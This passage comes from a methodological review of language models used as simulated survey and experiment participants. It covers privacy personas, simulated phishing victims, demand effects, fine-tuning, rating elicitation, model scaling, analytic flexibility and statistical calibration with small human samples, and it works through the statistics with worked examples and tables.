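Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, avoid this by starting from a real person's answers. Their system, NARRIVA, has a model summarise the answers in a short description of how the person thinks about privacy. It uses this to predict decisions the person has already made, and revises the description when the predictions are wrong. Finally, it predicts the person's answers to held-back questions.

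Across five datasets, these personas were 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than a model given no information about the person. The highest accuracy was 87%, on decisions about sharing data. The short descriptions worked about as well as the full list of answers, and a person can read and correct them. This is useful if a company wants to know why a simulated customer refused to share their location.

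If the improvement on that dataset was in the reported range, the model would have been right 70% to 81% of the time without knowing anything about the person, so the personas added only 6 to 17 points to reach 87%. Even a 6-point gain is more than Peng and colleagues got from adding over 500 answers to their demographic personas. One plausible reason is that NARRIVA's personas use answers about privacy to predict other answers about privacy, whereas Peng's team tested a much wider range of topics.

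Personas made from one survey could also predict the overall results of a different survey from a few years earlier or later. They did much less well when the surveys were almost a decade apart, by which time technology and attitudes had changed. A company would therefore need to continue asking real people about privacy to keep its personas up to date.

### Simulated victims of phishing and scams

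Phishing messages try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information such as a password. Organisations often send their own staff harmless imitations to see who falls for them, and researchers could compare the results with a simulation's. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites studies in which about 9% to 20% of people fell for such controlled tests.

The same paper tested language models that handle email on a user's behalf. With some instructions, they failed more than 97% of the time. These agents were meant to protect users rather than imitate them, and the worst instructions were chosen to make them fail. Still, the result is a reason for caution about simulating victims, because we can learn little about people from a failure rate that depends so heavily on the instructions.

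A researcher could adjust the instructions until the simulated rate matched the human one, but the simulation could still be wrong about which messages fool people. Suppose that 5% of employees fall for a fake parcel notice and 25% fall for a fake message from their manager. A simulation in which 15% fall for each has the right average but doesn't show that staff training should focus on the fake manager message. The simulation would also have to identify which employees are likely to be fooled. *SoK* (2025), a review of phishing written by language models, lists overconfidence, susceptibility to persuasion and curiosity among the traits that may make people less alert to the warning signs. A persona prompt can include all three, but the model may exaggerate their effects.

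In Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki's *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), Llama 3.1 played the recipient of a message and rated how likely it was to click, from 1 to 10. People often mispredict their own behaviour, and a model's prediction about an imaginary person is even less direct evidence of whether real people would click. Researchers would need to compare these ratings with real click rates before using them to estimate how many people a message would deceive.

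In *ScamAgents* (2025), people rated the plausibility of simulated scam calls at 3.4 on average, against 3.6 for transcripts of real ones. This is evidence that the simulated calls sounded realistic, but not that the simulated victims gave in as often as real victims would, or at the same point in the call.

A fair test would be relatively simple for ordinary phishing. An organisation that had already tested its staff could give the same messages to simulated employees and compare the results for each message and each group of staff, without deceiving anyone again. But researchers can't ethically run the human experiment for scams that take someone's savings, and records of real cases mostly leave out the people who hung up.

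### Studies that hide their purpose

If participants work out what a researcher hopes to find, they may change their behaviour to help, to look good or to be difficult. Psychologists call these changes demand effects. Someone who knows that a study is about scams will probably read every message more carefully than they do at home. Researchers therefore often use a cover story, such as telling participants that a study of deceptive messages is about how people organise their inbox.

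A model may recognise that a cover story is false because its training data included descriptions of the original experiment, as with the memorised results discussed earlier. It may also have been trained on so many descriptions of psychology studies that it recognises a new study by its form. Prompts for simulated participants make this easy, because they have to describe in words what a human participant would simply see.

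Prompts in SP-ABCBench often make it possible for the agent to tell what the researcher is interested in, even in the condition that is supposed to be neutral. In a human study of personalised advertising, a person who sees an ordinary advertisement has no reason to think about personalisation. The simulated participant, however, reads that there are "no messages about personalization or targeting", and then has to choose between reading on and opening the browser's advertising settings. In another test, the agent reads that an invitation includes "an elaborate confidentiality assurance". A person would receive the assurance itself, and might not read it or think it elaborate.

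Some evidence suggests that this kind of information changes models' answers. Naming Asch's conformity experiment made one of the models Bose tested conform most of the time. Barkett and colleagues provide a less dramatic comparison, using prompts that reveal progressively more about a lie detection task. The table shows the share of reviews that each model judged truthful, along with GPT-3.5 results from Markowitz and Hancock's earlier study.

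| What the prompt said | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the writer was lying or telling the truth | 99.4% | 79.5% | 57.5% |
| The text might be deceptive or truthful | 97.2% | 65.5% | 49.5% |
| Exactly half of the texts are deceptive | 66.7% | 55.5% | 56.5% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged far more reviews to be fake as the prompt revealed more, but its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.5% because the extra genuine reviews it rejected outnumbered the extra fakes it caught. The changes for o3 are small enough to be chance. In Markowitz and Hancock's study, people's truth bias varied by only about 5 points across the prompts, so a prompt that barely affects people can have a large effect on some models.

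All three prompts mention lying, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when the purpose is hidden. Markowitz and Hancock came closer to testing that. When they didn't ask GPT-4 to judge whether a message was honest, its answers showed no suspicion of deception. People usually don't suspect deception unprompted either, so hiding the purpose may make a model's answers more humanlike, as long as the cover story works on it.

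A researcher could give people and models the same task with a cover story, with no explanation, or with the true purpose stated, and check whether the explanation changes both groups' responses by the same amount. Asking a simulated participant afterwards what the study was about would be less informative, because the question can prompt it to invent a hidden purpose.

Researchers can also do less about simulated participants who see through a cover story. If five out of 100 people see through it, the researcher can exclude them and still have 95. But when one simulated participant does, most of the others running on the same model probably will too, and excluding them all would leave almost nobody in the study.

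## Will better models or richer personas close the gaps?

Longer personas should help if simulated participants differ from people because the model has too little information about each person. They probably won't help much if the cause is how companies train models or the fact that a model never gets tired.

### Why simulated participants differ from people

After training a model to predict text, companies use instruction tuning to make it follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This rewards a single good answer, but simulating a survey requires the whole range of answers. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had 45 models estimate how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, on topics from moral dilemmas to economic choices. Instruction tuning improved the estimates where most people agreed and worsened them where people were divided. The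 researchers attribute this to tuned models following the task better but also concentrating their estimates on fewer options.

Training can't fully explain the narrowed variation. Ku and colleagues also predicted their Taiwanese survey answers with a random forest, an ordinary statistical model with no instruction tuning. The standard deviation of its answers was 72% of the real one, compared with 67% to 85% for the three language models. Any method's best guesses about individual people will vary too little, because they leave out whatever the method has no information about. For example, if the guesses correlate with the real answers at 0.5, their standard deviation is half the real one.

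Ku and colleagues also removed the models' trained tendency to refuse requests. The answers became slightly more varied in one model and less varied in the other two. This is evidence against blaming safety training in general, but removing refusals left the rest of the instruction tuning in place.

Models may also read too much into personas. People usually mention facts about themselves because they are relevant, so a model trained on human writing may treat every detail in a persona as a clue to the answer. This would help explain the exaggerated group differences that Chen and colleagues found. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) had models play shoppers whose personas could include a statement about their finances. When that statement described the shopper as being "in danger", GPT-4o reacted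 very strongly in its ratings of personal care products, even though real people with serious money problems still buy products like toothpaste.

Training on human ratings can also make models' answers too agreeable. This fits the twins' favourable answers about technology and the simulated users who overrated an AI assistant. The evidence from shopping is less clear. Without a persona, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nearly every product a high rating, but so did the real shoppers, who averaged 4 out of 5. With personas, the simulated shoppers rated the less attractive products lower than people did. Researchers therefore can't correct for agreeableness by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating.

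In usability and deception studies, the assigned goal may matter more. An agent told to buy a jacket has nothing else to do, while a person may be half watching television and clicking where the button usually is. Li and colleagues note that people's security decisions are normally secondary to some other goal, and that a good decision brings no visible reward. Asking an agent about a privacy setting makes that setting the main task. This could explain why the agents took short routes through apps and left preticked boxes alone when the instructions didn't mention them. A direct test would give a model the same page twice, once with the privacy setting as the task and once with it as a distraction from another task.

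Models also don't get tired or lose track of what they have read. Researchers usually add to this difference from people by starting a new session for every question, which clears the model's memory of earlier ones. Lam and colleagues compared this procedure with asking GPT-5.4 all the questions in one prompt. The single prompt used 64% fewer tokens and matched people at least as well, but the answers still varied too little. Earlier answers can influence later ones in a long prompt, but it doesn't reproduce the boredom a person might feel by question 25.

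### Longer descriptions of each person

Adding detail to a persona helps only a little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured how far each person's answer was from the average answer to the same question, and checked whether the model predicted this difference. In Peng and colleagues' new studies of digital twins, GPT-4.1 accounted for 0.10% of the variation in these differences with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record of earlier answers. In all four datasets the paper examined, using the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

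Randomness explains only part of the variation that the digital twins failed to predict. People in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, and 61.2% of the variation in their answers persisted, so that much could in principle be predicted. The digital twins in that dataset accounted for 5.28% of the variation, about a twelfth of what was possible.

Most of the persistent variation was specific to particular questions. A customer may love a shop's app and hate its loyalty card, and a general description of the customer won't reveal either. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

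The personas contain some information that the models fail to use. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the same records, and it accounted for 9.00% of the variation in the new studies and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. However, the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, which a company with a new question would not have.

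Personas seem to work better when they contain information related to the question. On ten questions about policies, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific variation, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions. This is consistent with NARRIVA, which successfully used privacy answers to predict other privacy answers. A team testing a checkout page would probably learn more from a persona based on someone's last five online purchases than from one based on their whole life story. None of the four datasets included interviews, so personas based on long interviews could still do better, but to show this they would have to predict people's answers more accurately than the average answer does.

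More detail can also make simulated experiments worse. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 human studies and ran them on ten models with four kinds of prompt: one with no persona, one with an instruction to act as a human participant, one with added demographics and one with an added backstory. Their main score estimates the share of statistical tests on which the simulation and the human study support the same conclusion.

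Compared with no persona, the backstory raised the score for seven models and lowered it for three. With Gemini 3 Flash, the backstory raised the score from 0.50 to 0.67 in studies of individual thinking but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 in games where people respond to each other's choices. A backstory that improves the score in one kind of study may therefore not improve it in another.

### Telling a model to be less rational

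In tests by Liu and colleagues, telling the model to act as a human participant lowered the overall score for eight of the ten models, usually by a small amount. A researcher might give this instruction to make an overly careful model behave more like an ordinary person.

Li and colleagues tried prompts informed by theories of how people make security and privacy decisions. Across four models, these prompts raised the average SP-ABCBench score by 2.55 points out of 100. Behaviour scores rose by 3.05 points, but attitude scores fell by 1.85. The gain in behaviour is doubtful because that part of the benchmark gives higher scores to larger effects, not to effects closer to human size, so the prompts may have made the models exaggerate the effects.

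A researcher can tell a model that people overlook things, but would also need to specify which things. Otherwise, as with simulated phishing victims, a model told to be careless could match people's average failure rate but fail in different places than they do. The researcher could write a separate instruction for each part of the page, but would need human results to know what to write.

### Training a model on human answers

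Fine-tuning can make simulated answers look more human without making them more accurate. Ahn and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 on the new studies with a version that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on people's earlier answers.

| | GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, as a share of the human spread | 63% | 93% |
| Average error in a question's mean, on a 0–100 scale | 8.6 points | 20.3 points |
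| Variation accounted for by question-specific predictions | 4.3% | 1.7% |

The fine-tuned model's answers varied nearly as much as real people's, but the variation was assigned to the wrong people, and the averages moved further from the truth. Checking only the spread of answers would have made the fine-tuning look successful.

Fine-tuned models also do much better on the studies in their training data than on new ones. Socrates, a model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments, accounted for 7.57% of individual variation in those experiments but only 0.73% in 40 others. With another training method, the figure fell less, from 3.65% to 1.83%, but GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77% on the new experiments without any such training. Centaur's trouble with reworded moral scenarios fits this pattern. A model fine-tuned on a company's past customer surveys may likewise predict new surveys much less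 accurately than the ones it was trained on.

### Turning written answers into ratings

A more successful fix changes how the researcher asks for a rating. Maier and colleagues, who work at Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a number, it nearly always answered 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5. People mostly answered 4 or 5. So the researchers let the model reply in words and converted the reply into a rating:

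1. The model reads a shopper's demographics, sees the product idea and writes a short answer, such as that it would probably buy the product because it is easy to use.
2. Another program turns the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program compares this embedding with those of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale.
4. The more similar the answer is to a statement, the higher the probability of that rating. The researchers average the probabilities over six sets of statements.

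For example, if the similarities to the five statements were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, they would add up to 2. Dividing each by 2 gives probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%, and an average rating of 3.9. The method keeps some of the uncertainty in the answer, which would be lost in a single number.

| How GPT-4o gave its rating | Similarity to the real distribution (maximum 1) | Correlation with real product averages, relative to human retest |
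|---|---|---|
| A single number | 0.26 | 80% |
| Words, which the model then rated | 0.72 | 85% |
| Words, converted by semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90% |

The distribution improves a lot, which shows that some of the narrowed variation comes from how researchers ask. The ranking of products improves less. Even the model that nearly always answered 3 ranked them fairly well, because its occasional 2s and 4s went to the right products.

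The 90% score is further from perfect than it looks, because a simulation could in principle score above 100%. The researchers repeatedly split each product's real participants into two random halves and calculated how well the halves' average ratings correlated across products. They treated this number as the maximum possible correlation and divided the correlation between real and simulated averages by it. But both halves contain chance error, while a simulation could match each product's true average. If the halves correlated at 0.7, a perfect simulation would correlate with either half at √0.7, or about 0.84, and score about 120%.

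Removing the demographics from Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompts made its distribution of ratings even more realistic, with a similarity of 0.91, but its score for ranking products fell from 92% to 50%. The distribution was realistic mainly because the model's ratings were about as favorable overall as people's.

Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and say it is unclear how well the statements would work elsewhere. They also chose their two models after trying others. When they asked Gemini how relevant each product was, semantic similarity with new reference statements scored 82%, while having the model rate its own words scored 91%. The best method may therefore depend on the question. The products were also of a familiar kind that people discuss at length online.

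Above all, the method predicts stated intentions rather than purchases. Someone who says they will probably buy a new toothpaste may forget, find it too expensive or buy their usual brand out of habit. A simulation that copied the survey perfectly would make the same error about that person.

The researchers also promote the written answers as rich feedback on the products. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) tests whether simulated reasons can replace people's own. A statistical model learned how real people's reasons related to their intention to buy, then received simulated reasons instead. Real reasons gave the best predictions, and simulated ones often made the predictions worse. Designers can still use the simulated comments as ideas, but shouldn't count how many simulated customers made each complaint.

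### Larger and newer models

Several studies found that better models were not better stand-ins for human participants. In SP-ABCBench, GPT-4.1 Nano outperformed the larger GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 gained nothing from extended reasoning. In the Taiwanese survey, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) slightly outperformed one with 120 billion, perhaps because it had seen more Chinese text. But Hu and colleagues found that larger models in the same family generally did better, although more reasoning time didn't help. Their best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, where 0 means no better than assuming every answer is equally popular and 100 is perfect.

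Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 small models trained on the same text but differing in size and computing power, and 35 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most predictions of people's opinions and behaviour improved steadily with scale, though more slowly for populations that appear less often in online text.

But for at least a third of the behavioural tasks, they don't expect scale alone to improve models' performance. These tasks include choices between risky options and an experiment on how learning a new task interferes with an old one. On four of the five tasks they examined further, larger models still did no better than smaller ones after fine-tuning on human choices. These tests used only models without instruction tuning, so the results may not apply to the chatbots and agents that companies use.

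The strongest models of 2026 predict survey results better than weaker ones. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* and expressed each one's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give the same average error. On 961 questions from older surveys, small open models matched 6 to 8 people, GPT-6 Astra matched 21, and Claude Fable 5.2 matched 23. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the models matched between 7 and 49 people and ranked in almost the same order.

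This is progress, but a sample of 49 people is still small. If 60% of the population would say yes, the typical error with *n* people is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*), which is 10 percentage points for 23 people and 7 for 49. Results on individual surveys also varied widely around the average. Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 345 people on the General Social Survey, whose results it may have memorised, and as a sample of 13 to 79 on the other six. When the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so a researcher can't use one to check the other.

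Bang and colleagues mostly asked the models to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer. Having a model play sixteen separate people was not consistently better. A model can become better at estimating these shares while becoming worse at playing a participant. Suppose 40% of customers overlook a fee. A stronger model may have been trained on more text about online shopping and estimate that share more accurately, but it may find the fee every time it uses the page itself.

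Developers train models to complete tasks correctly, but study participants are often useful because they make mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models may give answers that are too idealised and consistent for this reason. But more capable models aren't always more careful. In the tests by Cuvin and colleagues, larger models fell for more deceptive designs, which also made their behaviour less like people's. The head-to-head studies of usability and deception used older models, so it is uncertain whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra gets stuck where people do.

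### Choosing the setup after seeing the results

Each of these repairs gives the researcher more choices. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins tested how much such choices matter. The human data came from 85 people who completed two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people with 252 combinations of model, settings, demographic detail and question format, and the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

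The most accurate setup used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. At a temperature of 0.5 the correlation was 0.00, and at 1.5 it was −0.18. All three settings are defensible, but they would lead a researcher to report a positive relationship, no relationship or a negative one.

Chance explains part of this, because 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins split the sample in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulated correlations differed from the human ones. But the range was just as wide among setups with a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model's replies much less random.

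Published results can also depend on the setup. Cummins repeated one of the studies in *Out of One, Many* with 66 setups and 500 of the original survey's respondents. In the original simulation, the pattern of relationships between answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Across the 53 setups that produced usable results, this correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Newer models did no better than older ones.

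A researcher who tries many setups will probably find one that matches the human result by luck. If each setup has a 5% chance of doing so, and the setups are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 will match is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Cummins showed the problem by choosing the best setup on half of the 85 people and testing it on the rest. Its error in the correlation rose from 0.003 to 0.381. In the larger study, the best setup held up much better, with its score falling only from 0.88 to 0.80.

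Preregistration would make it harder to present the best of many attempts as the only one. Researchers would state in advance what the simulation is for, which model version, prompt and settings they will use, and which human data the results have to match and how closely. Cummins also recommends reporting the results of every plausible setup, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on one of them.

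Preregistration wouldn't make a poor simulation accurate, and it is easier to cheat with simulated participants than with real ones. A simulation can take minutes, so a researcher could try a hundred setups in private and register only the best one. The best protection is to register the setup before anyone collects the human answers that will test it. Colgate-Palmolive could do this by registering its reference statements and model now, predicting the ratings of its next 20 product ideas, and later comparing those predictions with sales of the products it launches.

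## Combining a small human sample with many simulated answers

Statistical calibration uses answers from a small sample of people to correct a model's simulated answers. If Colgate-Palmolive registered its predictions for 20 products and all 20 turned out well, it might be tempted to stop asking people about the twenty-first. Calibration is more cautious because the company would still ask a small sample.

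### Why a good match may not carry over

Twenty successes out of 20 are weaker evidence than they seem, because a simulation that fails on 14% of products still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 right in a row. This calculation also assumes that the next product resembles the first 20. Hullman and colleagues cite a project in which the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when the studies involved socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Checking the models only on other topics would not have revealed this drop.

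A model can safely replace people only if it didn't see the study's materials in training and its errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. Hullman and colleagues take these conditions from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025). New material satisfies the first condition. A researcher who can list every setting of interest, such as all combinations of price, pack size and discount, can instead test a random selection of them on people. The model's average accuracy on that selection is then a fair estimate of its average accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised some of the settings.

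The second condition is much harder to establish, because good average accuracy doesn't guarantee it. To establish it for new products, the company would need people's ratings of them.

### How the correction works

An online shop wants to know what share of its customers trust its returns policy. It asks 500 randomly chosen customers, then has a model predict each one's answer from their age, region and past orders. The model also predicts the answers of 10,000 other randomly chosen customers from the same information.

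| | Share who trust the policy |
|---|---|
| Simulated answers for 10,000 customers | 80% |
| Simulated answers for the 500 customers | 78% |
| Real answers from the 500 customers | 60% |

Among the 500 customers, the real share is 18 points lower than the simulated one. The shop subtracts these 18 points from the 80% and gets a corrected estimate of 62%. This is slightly higher than the 60% from people alone because it adjusts for the 500 customers being, by chance, a little less trusting than customers in general, according to the model.

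Let *M* be the mean of the *N* simulated answers, *Y* the mean of the *n* real answers, and *m* the mean of the simulated answers for the same *n* people. The corrected estimate is *M* + (*Y* − *m*).

The simulation's bias cancels out of this formula. If the true mean is *μ* and the simulation is too high by *b* on average, then *M* averages *μ* + *b*. If the human sample is a random sample of the same population, *m* also averages *μ* + *b*, and *Y* averages *μ*. The estimate therefore averages (*μ* + *b*) + *μ* − (*μ* + *b*) = *μ*, whatever the size of *b*. Any single sample can still be off by chance, as Hullman and colleagues warn.

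Survey statisticians have long used corrections of this kind. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) generalised the idea in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their method makes no assumptions about the algorithm that supplies the predictions, and their examples come from fields such as astronomy and ecology. *The Mixed Subjects Design* applied the method to studies that combine people with language models.

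### How far to trust the simulation

The two-point adjustment in the example makes sense only if the model's predictions are related to customers' real answers. If the predictions are random guesses, the difference between 78% and 80% is noise, and the adjustment makes the estimate worse. Researchers therefore give the simulation a weight, *w*, and rewrite the estimate as *Y* + *w*(*M* − *m*). A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. With a weight of 0.5, the shop's estimate would be 61%. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even when the predictions are biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

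The best weight minimizes the variance of the estimate. Let *s* be the standard deviation of people's real answers, *t* that of the simulated answers, and *r* the correlation between the two across people. When *N* is very large, *M* hardly varies, so the variance of the estimate is (*s*² − 2*wrst* + *w*²*t*²) ÷ *n*. This is smallest when *w* = *rs* ÷ *t*, which gives a variance of *s*²(1 − *r*²) ÷ *n*, or 1 − *r*² times the variance from people alone.

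The effective sample size is the number of people needed to get the same precision without simulation, and here it is *n* ÷ (1 − *r*²). With 500 people, it is 500 ÷ 0.75, or about 667, for a correlation of 0.5, and 500 ÷ 0.96, or about 521, for a correlation of 0.2. The last column of the table shows what happens if the researcher uses a weight of 1 and the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones.

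| Correlation | 500 people are worth, with the best weight | 500 people are worth, with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 505 | 278 |
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.35 | 570 | 385 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 833 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 2,500 |

So fully trusting a weak simulation is worse than ignoring it. It does no harm here if the simulated answers vary less than real ones, because the weight can adjust for this. If they have half the spread, the best weight doubles.

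Generating more simulated answers helps only up to a point. With *n* people and *N* additional simulated answers, the variance factor is 1 − *r*²*N* ÷ (*N* + *n*). At a correlation of 0.5, a sample of 500 people gives the same precision as 571 people would alone if 500 simulated answers are added, and 656 if 10,000 are added. The equivalent sample never exceeds 667.

### The correlations found in practice

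Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, corrected simulated answers to three survey questions using 100 real answers each. Without correction, the four simulation methods missed the true averages by 35% to 86%. With correction and a well-chosen weight on the simulated answers, the average errors were 3% to 5%. The best weights for the three questions were about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05. A weight of 1 reduced precision in every case.

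*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on more than three million people as the larger sample. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) applied a version for experiments, in which the model predicts how each participant will respond. If one version of a page is shown, by chance, to more of the people predicted to buy, an ordinary regression adjusts for the imbalance.

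The table shows the gains from language models. Correlations marked as implied follow from the reported gains and the formula above.

| Study | Outcome | Correlation | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Mixed Subjects Design* | Choices in moral dilemmas | 0.35 (implied) | At most 13% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | Calories eaten in a day | 0.35 (implied) | 14% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | Standard of living compared with parents' | 0.25 (implied) | 6% |
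| Krsteski and colleagues | Rating of the Supreme Court | 0.11 (implied) | 1% |
| Wei and Zhu | 46 health questions, on average | 0.16 (implied) | 3% |
| Wei and Zhu | 37 opinion questions, on average | 0.17 (implied) | 3% |
| Arbour and colleagues | Organ donation, with different defaults | 0.13 | 2% |
| Arbour and colleagues | Green energy, with different defaults | 0.37 | 16% |
| Arbour and colleagues | Website visits after a marketing email | 0.11 | 1% |

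At these rates, adding simulated answers to a sample of 500 people would give the same precision as surveying between 505 and 580 people. Better models could raise the correlations, but people's inconsistency sets a limit. When people in Twin-2K-500 answered again, about 61% of the variation in their answers persisted. Even a model that predicted all of that variation would make a sample of 500 only as precise as one of about 1,290.

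Simpler methods often do better than language models. Wei and Zhu also trained ordinary statistical models on earlier answers to the same questions, and these gave average gains of 7% to 12%. In an experiment by Arbour and colleagues on an online platform, a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%, while each user's number of past conversions (such as purchases) reduced it by 15.5%. A language model is more useful for a question that nobody has answered before. When GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health, its predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.44, and a statistical model needed about 1,000 real answers to do as well.

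The correction also prevented large errors in the two experiments on defaults, which had 600 people each. These experiments compared asking people to opt in with asking them to opt out, the technique behind preticked boxes. The real difference between the two versions was 4 points for organ donation and 25 points for green energy. When Arbour and colleagues used digital twins to fill in how each person would have responded to the other version, both effects reversed direction, to −28 and −20 points. The regression using the same twins again gave 4 and 25 points, with slightly less uncertainty.

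### Deciding how many people to recruit

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe free software that divides a budget between people and predictions. The researcher first runs a pilot with both, to estimate how well the predictions match people's answers. In their example, the budget is $5,000, a person costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, each with a prediction for both versions of the experiment. The expected precision is that of about 1,900 people, although the same money would pay for only 1,000.

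But this example uses invented data, in which the correlations between predictions and outcomes are about 0.64 and 0.77. At a more typical correlation of 0.2, 970 people and 15,000 single predictions would be about as informative as 1,008 people. The researcher would gain the equivalent of eight people over a sample of 1,000, but the study would be more complicated.

When a survey has many questions, the researcher also has to decide how many people to ask each one. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, study how to decide this before anyone has answered. It makes sense to ask more people the questions whose answers the model predicts badly.

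### How the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is that the human sample represents the population. Suppose 20% of the shop's customers are over 65, but the shop recruits its 500 people through an app that hardly anyone over 65 uses.

| | Under 65 | Over 65 | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really trust the policy | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| Trust it in the simulation | 70% | 60% | 68% |

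In the human sample, the simulation is 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 58%, still 4 points above the truth. In general, with a weight of 1, the remaining error is the share of people left out of the sample multiplied by the difference between the simulation's error for them and its error for everyone else. Here that is 0.2 × (30 − 10), or 4 points. Adding simulated customers over 65 narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this error, because the shop has no real answers from that group to correct the simulation with.

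If the shop knows that older people are missing from its sample, it can sometimes give more weight to the few who did answer, but it can't do this if none did. Random selection doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Wei and Zhu point out that the method doesn't correct this sort of bias.

A correction that is right for the whole population can still be wrong for a group within it. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to simulated food diaries, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A researcher who wants to know about older or disabled users needs enough people from each group in the human sample to correct that group's simulated answers separately.

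The simulated answers for the human sample also have to come from the same process as all the others. The bias won't cancel if the developer updates the model halfway through, or if the researcher bases the real participants' personas on their survey answers but has a model invent the other 10,000. The personas have to match the population too, which is why Wei and Zhu took theirs from census data.

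The model must not have learned from the human answers used to correct it. Otherwise, it will predict those answers more accurately than it predicts other people's, and the correction will be too small. A researcher who fine-tunes a model therefore has to divide the human answers between training and correction. With 1,000 answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest bias by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

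Finally, the human sample has to be large enough to estimate both the gap and the weight. As a precaution, van Loon and Kanopka recommend choosing the weight using half of the people and applying it to the other half. For experiments, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* derives estimators that remain unbiased even in small samples, though an unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to use.

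### Usability tests

The correction applies to numerical estimates, but a usability test produces a list of problems from a handful of participants. A researcher could treat each problem as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a user overlooks the returns button. If 40% of users overlook it, the typical error with five participants is 22 percentage points. A simulation whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 with human answers would reduce that to 19 points if its answers were given the right weight, but five participants are too few to determine that weight.

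Many agents wouldn't provide even this much. If every simulated participant clicks in the same place, *M* and *m* are equal, and the correction changes nothing. This nearly happened in the click tests by Kuric and colleagues. The method also can't reveal a problem that neither the people nor the agents ran into.

Bang and colleagues use a different rule that suits small samples better. They treat the model's estimate as if it came from a fixed number of extra people and take the weighted average. For example, if 12 of 20 people say yes, the model estimates 80%, and the model is worth 23 people, the combined estimate is (20 × 60% + 23 × 80%) ÷ 43, or 71%. On average, this estimate is as accurate as one from 43 people. Calibration with a correlation of 0.2 would make an estimate from the same 20 people only as accurate as one from 21.

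However, the model's bias doesn't cancel. The rule is accurate on average over many questions but can be badly wrong on any one of them. Bang and colleagues found that the tenth of questions with the largest errors accounted for half of their best model's squared error.

A company could work out how many participants a model can stand in for in its own usability tests by comparing the model's past predictions with past results. If 40% of users typically fail a task and the model's estimates typically miss by 20 percentage points, the model is about as accurate as a test with 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2², or 6, people. The past tests would have to be fairly large, or the company would mistake chance variation in the human results for errors by the model.

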